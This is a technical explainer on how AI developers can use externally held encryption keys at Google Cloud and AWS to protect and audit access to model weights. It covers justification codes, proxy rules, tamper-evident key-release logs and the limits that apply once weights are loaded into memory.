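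Accepting the code CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING weakens a strict policy. When a technical fault prevents a more precise code, Google may use this one for customer access, automated operations, customer-requested support, or support that Google initiated to protect reliability. Google recommends that customers accept the code to avoid outages. A developer that does so but refuses GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE still permits access by some Google staff during a fault. Refusing CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING as well prevents this, but a fault in Google's labelling system could then stop the developer's model from loading.

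Some logging systems show REASON_UNSPECIFIED as an empty field. If the field is missing altogether, the customer never enabled the justification codes or somebody has turned them off. Someone who reviews the key-release record for a weights key needs to know the difference.

### Where Google's codes do not apply

Google offers the codes only within Assured Workloads, a product that limits a customer's projects to certain regions, services and support staff so that the projects comply with particular laws. Google calls each set of limits a control package. Some packages only log the codes. Others let the customer set a policy in Cloud KMS, and Google says "select sovereign control packages" let an external key manager enforce the policy exclusively.

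Under the European package, for example, customers can create resources only in 11 European regions, can create only external keys, and pay an additional charge of 5 percent, according to Google Cloud's *EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications*. Google Cloud's *Control packages* includes a Saudi Arabian package with access justifications, and the *Assured Workloads release notes* for August 2026 add a Swiss one. Google designed these packages for customers who must keep data within a jurisdiction. A developer whose machines are in the United States should ask Google whether any package available there allows enforcement outside Google's cloud.

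The European package also excludes services that a frontier developer may want. Its list of supported products includes virtual machines, Cloud Storage, Persistent Disk and Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs programs across many machines. The list omits Vertex AI, Managed Lustre and Cloud TPU, which rents out Google's own AI chips. Cloud EKM can protect data in Vertex AI and Managed Lustre, so a developer could use an external key there but could not count on receiving the justification codes. Coverage varies between packages. Google Cloud's 2026 update to another package lists Key Access Justifications alongside Vertex AI Training.

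Even with supported storage, the codes can be vague. Google Cloud's *Supported services* explains that Google can generate them reliably only if every service involved in a request has reached general availability for this feature, including services that store none of the customer's encrypted data. If one has not, the customer must also accept REASON_UNSPECIFIED, REASON_NOT_EXPECTED and CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING or risk outages. Accepting all three leaves the policy with little effect, because almost any access could then carry a code that reveals nothing about it.

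Google Cloud also exempts three features of its virtual machines and disks when customers use them with their own keys:

- **Local SSDs** are fast disks attached to the physical machine that hosts a virtual machine. They are a natural place to keep a working copy of the weights, so that a server does not have to fetch them again.
- **Automatic restart** brings a virtual machine back after a failure, so a model server could come back into service without a code that the developer can refuse.
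- **Machine image operations** save a virtual machine's configuration and disks for reuse. If the weights are on one of those disks, the image contains another copy of them.

The European package blocks local SSDs because customer-managed keys cannot encrypt them. It also stops customers from suspending a virtual machine, since Google would have to write the machine's state to a disk that these keys cannot encrypt. For a model server, that state would include the weights in memory. If a package lacks these blocks, a developer should impose them itself, at least on any machine that handles the weights. Loading is slower without local SSDs, because the weights have to come from a network disk or Cloud Storage each time.

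After a customer creates an Assured Workloads folder, Google may need up to 24 hours to enable justification codes for an external key manager. It advises customers not to refuse requests in production during that time. Customers can avoid this gap by waiting a day before uploading any weights.

### What AWS sends instead of a reason

A proxy for AWS receives request metadata with each request to encrypt or decrypt. AWS's *Control access to your external key store* says that a proxy may use this metadata to apply its own rules, independently of the permissions the customer has set inside AWS. These rules are optional, so a developer that buys a proxy should check that it supports them.

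For a weights key, the most useful rule is one for loading the finished file from S3. It could treat the fields like this:

| Field | What it contains | Rule for loading the weights |
|---|---|---|
| awsPrincipalArn | The user or role that called AWS KMS, or the name of an AWS service | Accept only the role that the loading servers use |
| kmsKeyArn | The KMS key, with its region and the account that owns it | Accept only the KMS key for the weights |
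| kmsOperation | The KMS command that led to the request | Accept only Decrypt |
| kmsViaService | The AWS service that made the call on the caller's behalf, if any | Accept only S3 |
| awsSourceVpc and awsSourceVpce | The private network and the entry point the call came through, if any | Leave untested when S3 makes the call |
| kmsRequestId | A number that also appears in AWS CloudTrail | Record it, but do not test it |

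Suppose Alice, an employee with permission to use the key inside AWS, asks AWS KMS directly to decrypt the data key. AWS KMS approves her request and forwards it to the proxy, which refuses it because Alice is not the loading role and S3 did not make the call. AWS KMS returns an error to her, and the developer's log shows her name, the time and, if the proxy follows AWS's logging advice, the rule that blocked her.

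The rule also rejects ReEncrypt, which could otherwise re-encrypt the data key under a wrapping key inside AWS. If an AWS service makes the request under its own identity, the caller field contains the service's name or just "AWS Internal", and the proxy refuses that too. The rule does not stop a thief who has taken over a loading server, because the thief has the right role and can request the file from S3 normally. It also does not cover uploads, which need a separate rule for the role that writes new models.

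The network fields appear only if the call to AWS KMS came through a private entry point and the caller belongs to the same account as the key. They are normally missing when S3 makes the call for a server. A developer that wants to test which network a request came from can have its own software decrypt the files and call AWS KMS through a private entry point. It can then require that requests come from the network where its servers run, but it gives up the test for S3.

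A list of permitted commands also blocks any new command by default. AWS gives the example of a future BulkDecrypt command that could reach the proxy through the existing Decrypt operation. The proxy must not reject such a request as malformed, but it may refuse to authorise it. A developer can then decide whether its loading role needs the new command before anyone uses it on the weights.

AWS also recommends that customers be able to restrict an external key to particular callers, partly because two AWS accounts can each create a KMS key that points to the same external key. The second account could not decrypt the first account's weights, because AWS binds each wrapped data key to the KMS key that produced it. Having the proxy check the KMS key adds some protection against account setup mistakes.

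AWS's fields identify which of the developer's staff or servers is making a request, but not why an AWS system is making one. Google's codes distinguish several kinds of access by Google's staff, but put every permitted use by the developer's own accounts under a single code, which the key manager can narrow only by using the account lists. AWS's approach seems more useful for model weights, because a developer can usually name in advance the few roles that should load a model and refuse everyone else, without having to judge the provider's reasons.

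### Google's grounds for trust

A justification is Google's statement about its own request, and Google has given several reasons to believe it. In the 2019 announcement, Valente wrote that Google cannot decrypt a customer's stored data unless the customer approves. He also described an "integrity commitment", under which Google protects the controls and justifications so that they work as described.

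The claim about approval depends mostly on the wrapping key being held outside Google, and it holds only while no data key remains in memory. The commitment is the only assurance that the stated reason is true. Valente did not say what would count as a breach, how a customer would discover one or what compensation would follow. A developer that plans to rely on the codes should want these terms in its contract.

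Google's internal controls are better evidence. According to Google Cloud (2020), its staff cannot access customer data by default. Staff with permission must use a trusted device and a physical security key, and an access tool then evaluates their role and a justification such as a support ticket. Some tools also require a second employee's approval. Google also uses a system called Binary Authorization for Borg to check that the code it runs in production was properly reviewed.

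This last control matters most for the justifications because it makes it harder for one employee, or an intruder using that employee's account, to alter the program that classifies key requests. But customers cannot see the logs that would reveal an exception, because Google keeps them for its own security team. The paper also acknowledges that "one hundred percent perfect security does not exist" and that highly privileged employees remain a particular risk.

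Google also sells Access Transparency, which gives customers a log of the actions its staff take on their data, with the reason for each action and the office the person works from. The reason codes in this log resemble the justification codes for key requests, but Google Cloud warns that the two sets are not equivalent and that customers should not compare them directly. A mismatch between the two logs is therefore weak evidence of a false code.

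Access Approval requires Google's administrators to get the customer's permission before accessing the customer's data. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the customer receives a message about the request, and Google verifies a cryptographic signature on the approval before it grants access. By default, Google manages the signing key and may approve a request automatically during an urgent outage.

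A developer can close this exception by using its own signing key, which it may keep in an external key manager, together with Key Access Justifications. Google processes an administrator's request only if it has a signature made with that key and the key's policy accepts the associated code. This is stronger than a promise because Google cannot produce the signature without the developer's key. Its weakness is that Google's own software checks the signature. A valid signature proves that the developer approved one request, but it does not rule out access through a path where the software required no signature.

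An independent audit could test much of this. Google's 2020 paper mentions regular audits by its own team and by outside firms, but it does not say that they examined the justifications, which were still in preview at the time. A developer needs an audit that samples key requests and compares each code with the support ticket, system job or customer action behind it. The audit would also have to look for requests that bypassed the classification system, and a general security certificate cannot replace either test.

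### Who can choose the code

Google's controls make false codes less likely, but Google runs them, and the developer wants to check Google's requests. Whoever controls the system that writes the code can choose the code. A thief with that control would use CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS or GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION rather than GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW, because according to Google's guidance, a customer who refuses either of the first two shuts down its own service.

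A little probability makes the objection more exact. Let *T* be a theft of the weights through the provider's systems, and let *r* be the reason code on a request. How far the code should change the developer's suspicion depends on this ratio:

P(*r* | *T*) / P(*r* | no theft)

If most honest loads have the code CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS and a thief who can choose would choose it too, both probabilities are high, their ratio is close to 1, and the developer learns almost nothing from the code. But if an inquisitive support engineer has to use Google's normal tools, those tools would probably give the request a staff code, which is rare among honest loads, and a strict policy would refuse the request.

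The codes are therefore useful against some of the people on RAND's list. They can stop an ordinary insider, a well-meaning engineer or a legal request that Google labels correctly. They offer little protection against the intelligence agencies in RAND's top two classes, which could target the classification system itself, and none against a thief using the developer's own credentials, because the approved code would accurately describe that access.

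AWS's metadata has the same weakness, although it looks more factual. Under the AWS specification, there is "no expectation" that a proxy will validate the metadata beyond checking the signature on the whole request. The signature shows that the sender had the signing secret and that nobody changed the request in transit, but not that the loading role made the call. Someone who controls AWS KMS could enter that role as the caller, S3 as the service and Decrypt as the command, and the rule for the weights key would approve the request.

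Developers can rely less on these statements by checking requests against their own information. A developer knows when it plans to load a model and on how many servers. Its deployment system, running outside AWS, could notify the proxy of each load, and the proxy would refuse requests to decrypt the weights at any other time. A thief inside AWS could still hide a request among the genuine ones during a planned load, but the developer might notice more requests than its servers should need. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine has loaded, could add evidence about where the weights are going.

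## What the provider cannot forge, and what it can

The provider cannot edit a key-release record that the developer keeps on its own machines, which is an advantage over the provider's audit log. But a record must have four properties to be unforgeable, and an externally held key supplies only two of them.

| Property | What the provider could do without it | Does the external key supply it? |
|---|---|---|
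| Permanence | Change or delete an old entry | Yes, if the developer keeps the record out of the provider's reach |
| Completeness | Obtain a key release that leaves no entry | Yes, if four premises hold |
| Genuineness | Create a misleading entry by sending a request that no load or upload called for | No |
| Accuracy | Put a false caller, service or reason in a request | No |

The log's permanence depends on who keeps it, and its completeness depends on the provider needing the external key. Neither condition helps ensure that the logged requests are genuine or accurate, because the provider writes them.

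### Keeping the record out of reach

The provider cannot withdraw a request once it has reached the developer's proxy. None of the four operations in AWS's interface reads or changes a log, and the commands Google can send for coordinated keys affect only the keys.

A developer can still lose this advantage. AWS lets a proxy write its log to CloudWatch, AWS's own monitoring service, and points out that the customer can then see measurements from the proxy and from AWS KMS side by side. This is convenient for tracking response times, but if CloudWatch holds the only copy of the key-release record, AWS has custody of both logs.

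Keeping the record at home raises a different doubt, which is whether the developer's own staff could have altered it. A hash chain makes this harder to do unnoticed. Each entry comes with a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes an old entry, every later fingerprint changes too. The developer can send the latest fingerprint to an auditor every hour, and the auditor can later confirm that the entries up to that hour have not changed. The auditor learns nothing about who sent the requests.

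AWS recommends that the proxy log the request metadata, processing time and result, but does not require any of this, so a proxy can meet the specification without keeping any record. AWS does forbid logging the AWS-encrypted data key that the proxy handles.

The key manager creates a 16-byte authentication tag for each data key it wraps at upload, and AWS KMS sends the same tag back with every later request to open that data key. If the proxy also logs the tag both times, the developer can tell which upload a request relates to. Without the tag, a request for the newest model and a request for an old test file could look identical, with the same role, key and service.

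### Why an empty record means something

If CloudTrail shows no key use overnight, an intruder who controlled AWS KMS may simply have left the entry out. A blank night in the developer's own record is much better evidence, because of an argument with four premises:

1. This wrapping key protects every stored copy of the weights.
2. The wrapping key exists only in the external key manager.
3. Nobody can open a wrapped data key without sending a request to that key manager.
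4. The key manager logs every request before answering it.

It follows that the record contains every opening of a wrapped data key for the weights.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) uses the term "transparent decryption" for systems in which decrypting something inevitably produces evidence of the decryption. One proposed use is for search warrants, where the police could open a suspect's data but not in secret.

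In the minimal version, anyone who wants data decrypted first records the request in a log. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of its entries in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. Programs called trustees hold shares of the decryption key. Each trustee stores the latest top hash it has seen and verifies the log data it receives. The person whose data is requested can then find the request in the log.

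A developer's key manager takes the place of the trustees and usually of the log as well. The guarantee is weaker because it depends on one organisation's software and settings, and because it covers decrypting the data keys but not every later use of them. How much weaker it is depends on the four premises, all of which a developer can test.

**Every stored copy is encrypted under the external key.** This premise is the most likely to be false, especially for a model older than the key. The developer may have first stored the weights under a provider-managed key. Choosing a new key for future uploads does not re-encrypt the files already in storage, and re-encrypting those files does not change old versions, disk snapshots, machine images or the provider's backups. Anyone who can use the old key can decrypt those copies without sending a request to the external key manager.

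New exceptions also appear over time. A training run may save its checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model, to a disk encrypted under another key. An engineer may copy the weights to a second cloud, or someone may use ReEncrypt to put a data key under a wrapping key held inside AWS.

A developer can look for copies of the weights that the external key does not protect by listing every large file in every account and region, along with the key that protects it. The developer can also prevent new exceptions by blocking any upload that does not name the external key. A more direct test is to disconnect the key manager during planned maintenance and try to load each known copy. Any copy that still loads after the data keys left in memory have expired is not protected by the external key.

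Neither check can find a copy that an intruder has hidden, because the provider's own systems produce the list of files. For an existing model, the developer can therefore become more confident in this premise but cannot prove it. The developer is in a better position with a new model if it uses the external key from the first checkpoint.

The premise that the wrapping key exists only in the key manager is false if there is a second copy elsewhere. The developer may have once imported the same key into the provider's KMS, or a vendor may have kept a backup. AWS does not check for other copies when a developer registers a key, and it accepts keys from software-only key managers.

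The developer should generate the key inside an HSM, mark it as non-exportable from the start, and keep a list of the HSMs that hold backups. It should also limit the key to encryption and decryption. The AWS interface accepts keys that are also permitted to do other things, such as wrap or derive other keys, but the developer would then have to monitor each extra use. The same precautions apply to old versions of the key for as long as any stored file depends on them.

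A wrapped data key is meant to be opened only by a request through the proxy that keeps the record. No published attack on AES-256 comes close to opening one without the wrapping key. A more realistic risk is that someone could bypass the proxy and use the wrapping key through an administrator's console, a second proxy or a stolen login to the HSM.

Comparing the proxy's log with the HSM's own log would expose this, but the two totals should not be equal. When AWS KMS requests a hash of a newly wrapped data key, AWS recommends that the proxy first decrypt the result as a test. Each such upload therefore causes one decryption that AWS KMS never requested:

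decryptions in the HSM = successful Decrypt requests + Encrypt requests with a hash

On a day with 40 loads and 2 uploads, the HSM should show 42 decryptions. A 43rd would mean that the proxy had repeated a test or that someone had bypassed the proxy.

This premise also fails, regardless of any test results, if someone in AWS's systems keeps the data key when AWS KMS generates it. That person would never need to have the key decrypted, so the record would include the upload but not a later theft.

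The proxy should log each request before answering it. AWS KMS waits only 250 milliseconds for a reply, which tempts vendors to answer first and write the log afterwards. If the proxy crashes in between, the data key has gone out without a record. A full disk or a broken connection to the log server can have the same effect.

A well-designed proxy writes a log entry when a request arrives, confirms that the entry is safely on disk, and only then contacts the key manager. It adds the outcome afterwards. If an entry has no outcome, the developer should assume that the key was released. AWS publishes a test client that checks whether a proxy follows its specification, but logging is optional, so passing is no evidence that the proxy logs anything. To test the logging, the developer can fill the log disk on a test system and request a decryption. If the proxy grants the request, it can release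 keys without logging the release.

For Google, the third premise depends on the same division of keys as at AWS. In GCP Podcast's *Assured Workloads with Key Access Justifications with Bryce Buffaloe and Seth Denney*, Denney, who leads the technical work on the justifications, said that Google's services have to "ask the key manager to do the encryption or decryption itself", both for operations a customer starts and for Google's background jobs. This describes the normal design, and the double encryption supports it, but the other three premises depend largely on the developer's own practices.

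### Requests that nobody needed

The developer's proxy logs the requests that the provider chooses to send it. Someone in control of AWS KMS could ask the proxy to decrypt the weights' data key when no server was starting. If the proxy approved, the log would correctly record a key release, but it would be wrong to infer that a model had been loaded.

An intruder might do this to create noise. If a dozen unexplained requests arrive every night for a month and turn out to be harmless, the staff who review them may stop looking and miss a harmful one. An intruder could also put an employee's name on the requests so that investigators suspect the wrong person. The provider can add misleading entries, but it cannot remove the entry for a theft. A developer that refuses requests outside its planned loads, and investigates the refusals, makes misleading entries less useful to an intruder.

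For the same reason, different parts of an entry deserve different amounts of trust:

| Part of the entry | How the developer knows it |
|---|---|
| Time of the request | Its own clock |
| Which wrapped data key the request concerned | The authentication tag, which its own key manager checked |
| Whether it released the data key | Its own key manager |
| Caller, network, service and KMS command | AWS KMS stated them |
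| Reason code | Google stated it, and could state it falsely |

The key manager uses the authentication tag to reject any package it did not create, and a guessed tag has about one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being correct. The developer can therefore be confident about which file's data key it released, even if everything else in the request was false.

Suppose an entry records a release to the loading role at 02:00:03. The developer knows only that someone able to sign requests as AWS KMS had the key manager decrypt the data key for a particular file at that time, and stated that the loading role had asked for it.

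### What a stored request would prove in court

"Someone able to sign as AWS KMS" covers more people than it should. When a developer sets up an external key store, it creates a secret and gives a copy to AWS. AWS KMS uses the secret to sign every request, in a scheme called Signature Version 4 (SigV4). In simplified form, the signature *σ* is

*σ* = HMAC(*K*, *m*)

HMAC is a hash that depends on a key. The key *K* comes from the shared secret, the date, the AWS region and the service name. The message *m* contains the time and a hash of the whole request. The proxy has the same secret, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results. AWS also recommends rejecting any request with a timestamp more than five minutes off, to stop anyone from recording a valid request and sending it again later.

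This works well for the developer's own purposes. If it has kept the secret safe, a valid signature means that AWS KMS sent the request. But the developer could have computed the same signature itself for a request it invented. If it showed a court a signed request from its files, AWS could reply that the developer had recently forged it. A deposited hash-chain fingerprint would rule out forgery after the deposit, but the developer could still have forged the request at the time it was supposedly sent.

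Anyone who steals the secret can also call the proxy and create entries in the record, so a strange entry does not prove misconduct at AWS. Calling the proxy does not by itself expose the weights, because the data key it returns is still under AWS's layer of encryption.

AWS KMS used to be able to identify itself with mutual TLS, so a thief who had only the shared secret could not connect. TLS is the protocol that protects web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the caller also presents one and proves that it has the matching private key.

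Even then, the developer could not prove to others what AWS KMS had requested. The caller's private key signs the handshake that opens a connection. The requests that follow use temporary keys that both ends share, so either end could have produced them. A saved handshake might convince an expert that AWS KMS had connected, but not that it had asked for a particular data key.

Since 15 June 2026, a proxy that requires mutual TLS has been unable to communicate with AWS KMS. AWS attributes this to a Google Chrome rule change that bars the certificate authorities Chrome trusts from issuing certificates that identify a caller. Older AWS instructions still recommend mutual TLS.

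Developers must now rely on SigV4 alone to authenticate AWS KMS. They can make a stolen secret less useful by connecting through a private network, where the customer allows AWS KMS's service identity to connect, and by replacing the secret often. AWS recommends that proxies accept two secrets at once so that customers can replace a secret without interruption.

Google instead authenticates itself with a JSON Web Token, a short signed statement that it generates. *Set up TLS and authentication on the KMES Series 3*, a guide from the key manager maker Futurex, explains how the key manager checks this token. The administrator enters Google's account service as the issuer, along with the location of Google's public keys. The token's audience must be the key manager's own address, and Futurex's *Cloud key management* notes that the address has to match exactly. The administrator then gives permission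 to wrap and unwrap keys only to the Google account that Google Cloud assigns to the customer's project for external key requests.

Google signs the token with a private key that the developer does not have, so the developer cannot forge it. A court could check a stored token against Google's public keys and conclude that Google issued it for that project and key manager. Google may replace its public keys, so for this check to work years later, the developer also needs to archive them with independent evidence of the date.

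The token does not prove what Google requested. Futurex describes no signature over the request, which contains the wrapped data key and the reason code. If the request is unsigned, a developer could take a genuine token from a routine load and store it with an invented request dated to the same hour. A stored Google request is therefore better evidence than a stored AWS request that the provider made contact, but hardly better evidence of what the provider requested.

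Google does sign whole documents for Access Approval. Google Cloud says a customer can validate a signature over the complete approved request and compare the signed text with the request's contents. If both providers signed every key request this way, each with a private key that only it held, the developer could prove what each provider had asked for. The signature would not prove that the stated caller or reason was true, but the provider could no longer deny having stated them.

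Until then, a developer that expects to need the record in a dispute should settle its status in the contract, for example by having the provider accept it as correct unless the provider's own log contradicts it. For its own purposes, the developer can rely on the record without a signature that would hold up in court, as long as its engineers know that nobody has tampered with the proxy.

### Comparing the two logs

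AWS says it is particularly important to log the request number, because it lets a customer match each entry in the key-release record to an entry in CloudTrail. A matching CloudTrail entry is also more persuasive to outsiders than a SigV4 signature, because AWS wrote the entry and a court can order AWS to produce its records.

In an invented example, a developer plans to start three servers at 02:00, each of which needs one decryption. The next morning, the developer compares the two logs. The real numbers are much longer.

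| Number | Key-release record | CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|
| 7c01 | 02:00:03, loading role, released | 02:00:03, loading role, success |
| 7c02 | 02:00:04, loading role, released | 02:00:04, loading role, success |
| 7c03 | 02:00:04, loading role, released after 310 milliseconds | 02:00:04, loading role, failure |
| 7c04 | 02:00:06, loading role, released | 02:00:06, loading role, success |
| 7c05 | No entry | 02:41:17, Alice, permission denied |
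| 7c06 | 03:12:50, loading role, released | No entry |
| 7c07 | No entry | 03:40:22, loading role, success |

Requests 7c01, 7c02 and 7c04 fit the plan. On request 7c03, the proxy took longer than 250 milliseconds, so AWS KMS timed out and the server tried again with 7c04. That retry explains why the record has four releases for three servers. Alice's request, 7c05, is not in the developer's log because she lacked permission, and AWS KMS checks permissions before it contacts the proxy.

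Request 7c06 needs investigation because the developer's key manager released a data key that AWS has no record of requesting. CloudTrail may have lost the entry or not delivered it yet. Someone may have stolen the shared secret and made up a request number. Or someone inside AWS KMS may have used the secret without leaving a trace in CloudTrail, which is the theft that an external key is supposed to reveal.

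The authentication tag shows whether the request concerned the weights. If it did, the developer should block all uses of the key except planned loads and replace the shared secret. Further unmatched requests signed with the new secret would point to AWS KMS or to a continuing leak in the developer's own systems.

Request 7c07 casts more doubt on the record itself. According to CloudTrail, AWS KMS decrypted a data key, which it should not have been able to do without the developer. If CloudTrail is right, one of the premises is false. The proxy may have answered without logging the request, someone may have removed the log entry, or a second copy of the wrapping key may exist. The CloudTrail entry could also be wrong. The HSM's own log would help distinguish these cases, because an extra decryption there would mean the request arrived and the proxy failed to record it.

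Some mismatches are normal. If both keys are external, a single ReEncrypt command can produce two entries with the same number in the developer's record, a Decrypt for the old key and an Encrypt for the new one. Health checks can also cause mismatches. AWS advises that proxies run them with a separate test key, because customers who see regular activity on a real key without a matching CloudTrail entry "may find it confusing or suspicious".

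Comparing the logs is a good way to find missing entries, but even a perfect match is weak evidence that the entries are true. For 7c01, the loading role appears as the caller in both logs, but AWS KMS supplied the name in the developer's log. An intruder who could put a false caller in the request could probably put the same one in CloudTrail.

The comparison takes more work with Google. Google Cloud explains that the customer must first turn on audit logging for the project that contains the key, so an empty log may only mean that logging was off. Google's instructions for viewing justifications do not describe a request number shared with the key manager, so a developer may have to match entries by key, operation, time and reason code. This becomes unreliable when many servers start at once. Google Cloud also publishes a running count of requests to external key managers. Comparing that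 count with the developer's own is a crude check, but it would reveal a discrepancy.

### When Microsoft lost its customers' logs

Provider logs can fail even without an intruder. In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs. Microsoft told customers in a notice, quoted by Business Insider, that a bug had caused some of its monitoring agents, the programs that collect log data, to malfunction between 2 and 19 September while uploading the data to its internal logging platform. According to Heimdal Security, Microsoft's engineers had exposed the bug while fixing an unrelated one in the collection service. Techzine reported that Microsoft started investigating on 6 September and did not fix the problem until 30 September.

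Microsoft said the loss did not result from a security compromise and that it had informed all affected customers. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, knew of two customers who had lost data and had not heard from Microsoft. These customers could not easily have discovered the loss themselves, because a log with missing entries can look the same as a log from a week with little activity.

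The affected services included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Azure Trusted Signing, which signs customers' software. Trusted Signing is the closer parallel to a weights key because Microsoft both held the signing keys and logged their use. That log was potentially incomplete, so a customer could not have shown from it alone that nobody had signed malicious software in its name that month. Heimdal Security's list of affected services does not name Azure's key management services, but it includes diagnostic data sent through Azure Monitor, a common route for key logs.

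Azure had no external key product at the time. With one, a developer would have had a second record that did not pass through Microsoft's monitoring agents, and a daily comparison of the two would have exposed the gap as soon as Microsoft's entries began to go missing. If each log loses one entry in a hundred by accident, and the losses are unrelated, both lose the same entry only once in ten thousand entries. This does not apply to deliberate omissions, because an intruder in the provider's systems would choose which entries to remove.

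A customer that reads logs itself can also notice what its provider has missed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, US officials reviewing their logs in 2023 discovered that a state-linked group had broken into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, and alerted Microsoft. The group had stolen more than 60,000 emails from the State Department.

The developer's own logging software could have a bug like Microsoft's. Microsoft's customers could evidently still sign in while their sign-in logs were missing entries. But a key manager that logs each request before answering it would stop releasing data keys when its log failed, and the developer would find out when its next server could not load the model.

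## What happens after the key is released

When the developer's key manager grants a request, it adds one entry to the key-release record. The provider's systems then have the plain data key *d*, and soon afterwards a server has the plain weights *W* in its memory. Later reads add nothing to the record.

Both providers acknowledge this limit. Google Cloud's justifications stop once data is in use, and AWS says cutting off the external key stops all decryption except by services that "briefly cache the data keys". Those keys work until the cache expires or the customer deactivates the resource. One entry in the record can therefore represent one read or millions, depending on how the storage service handles data keys.

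### How many reads one release covers

The record is most detailed when S3 uses a separate data key for each object (a stored file). S3 then calls AWS KMS on every request for an encrypted object, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, so a server that reads a file twice causes two key releases. Download software often fetches a large file in pieces, with a separate request for each, so a file fetched in eight pieces should cause eight releases.

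In 2020 AWS introduced S3 Bucket Keys, which can cut the cost of these calls by up to 99 percent. With this feature on, AWS KMS generates a key *b* for a whole bucket, a top-level container for files in S3. The developer's key manager wraps *b* instead of each file's data key. S3 keeps *b* for a limited time and uses it to create the files' data keys. While S3 has *b*, it can open those files without calling AWS KMS, and it does not check the reads against the key's access policy. AWS calls *b* short-lived but does not say how long S3 keeps it.

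S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester. Originally, every new session of a role counted as a separate requester. AWS's *Enhance savings for read-heavy workloads with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes a later change that lets all sessions with the same role and policy share one key. Model servers normally run under a single role, so hundreds of them could start up after a single key release.

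AWS recommends bucket keys to customers with compliance requirements for encryption, and supports them for external keys. This is poor advice for a developer that chose an external key to get an independent record. CloudTrail would record only the bucket, and the authentication tag, which otherwise identifies the file a request concerned, would identify only *b*. The developer should leave the feature off for its weights and check the setting on each file, because whoever uploads a file can override the bucket's setting. The same problem arises with Oracle, which offers a similar bucket-level key and recommends it for AI workloads that repeatedly read large numbers of files.

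An encrypted disk can also need very few key releases. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, AWS sends a single request to decrypt the disk's data key when a customer attaches the disk to a virtual machine. The decrypted key then stays in AWS's Nitro hardware, which encrypts and decrypts the disk's traffic, until the customer detaches the disk. During that time, the machine could read the whole disk repeatedly without another release.

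Google is less specific about reuse. According to its guide to customer-managed keys for Cloud Storage, a service account decrypts a file automatically when someone reads it, provided the account still has permission and the key still works. Operations with external keys count against a quota. The guide does not specify whether Cloud Storage ever reuses a data key for a second read. A developer can find out by reading a test file a hundred times and counting the new entries in its own record.

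### Loading a model in 500 files

Suppose the two terabytes of weights are stored as 500 files of 4 gigabytes each, and 200 servers load them. If every file has its own data key, S3 reuses none of them, and each server fetches each file in one request, the number of releases is

500 × 200 = 100,000

If one data key covers the whole model and each server obtains it once, the number is

1 × 200 = 200

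The developer can arrange the second case by encrypting all 500 files with the same *d* before uploading them. The count is the same if the developer instead gives each server its own encrypted disk with a copy of the files.

| Arrangement | Releases | What the record shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data key per file, no reuse | 100,000 | Each request for each file | What a server did with a file after opening it |
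| One data key for the whole model | 200 | Each time a server obtained the key | Which files the server opened, or how often |
| One encrypted disk per server | 200 | Each time a server attached a disk | Which files the server read, or how often |
| Bucket key, all servers in one role | As few as 1 | That the role opened something in the bucket | How many servers or files were involved |

The longest record, which logs each file's key release separately, is the most informative. If a server crashes after loading 120 files, the developer sees 120 releases for it instead of 500. If someone downloads an extra copy of the model through S3, the count for every file rises from 200 to 201. With a single data key, the extra copy might add only one entry, which is easy to mistake for a server restart, and with a bucket key it might add none.

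Separate data keys also limit the damage if one leaks. Each decrypts only 4 gigabytes, or 0.2 percent of the weights, whereas a single data key for the model would decrypt all of them. But separate keys do little against an intruder who controls S3, because all 500 keys pass through it every time a server loads the model.

Even the longest record may not show which machine received which file. If all 200 servers use the same role, the provider may identify them only by that role. The developer can then compare the totals with its deployment plan, but it cannot track an individual copy of the weights.

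### Weights in memory

Once loading has finished, each of the 200 servers in the example has an unencrypted copy of the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the developer Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, explains that the copies must be unencrypted because the hardware needs direct access to the weights to multiply the user's input by them and produce an answer. The paper also considers homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, but finds it not yet mature enough for models of this size.

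The weights usually pass through the memory of the server's main processor on their way to the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. They then stay in the accelerators' memory as long as the server is serving users. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider can read the memory because it controls the underlying machine.

A server might also write the decrypted weights to a local disk that Google exempts from its access justifications, or save them to storage encrypted with a different key. The developer's key manager would not control access to either copy.

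### Testing the claim that "the provider cannot decrypt"

Providers and key vendors often sum up the benefit of an external key by saying that the provider cannot decrypt the customer's data. Whether this is true depends on where the data is and what the provider's systems already have:

| Situation | Can the provider read the weights without a new release? |
|---|---|
| The weights are in storage, the customer refuses all requests, and no data key remains in the provider's systems | No |
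| The weights are in storage, but a service still has a data key or a bucket-level key | Yes, until the service erases it |
| Someone in the provider's systems kept a copy of the data key | Yes, for any stored copy that uses it |
| An ordinary server has loaded the weights | Yes, from the server's memory |
| A server with working memory protection has loaded the weights | Only by defeating the hardware or the software inside |

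The protection in the first row lasts only as long as the key manager stays secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could copy encrypted weights now and store them until they can be decrypted, for example after a break-in at the key service.

Refusing new requests does not close files that are already open. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes a virtual machine with an encrypted disk. If the customer disconnects its external key store, the machine continues to read and write to the disk using the data key in the Nitro hardware. If someone then detaches the disk, attempts to reattach it fail while the external key is unavailable.

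Google can shut down a virtual machine after the customer revokes the key for one of its disks. Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys* says that the customer must choose this setting for the machine in advance, and that the shutdown may take up to 7 hours. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry two terabytes out of the building in about four and a half hours. Google counts disabling a key, deleting it or removing permissions on it as revocation. A developer that instead sets its own key manager to refuse requests should test whether this triggers the shutdown.

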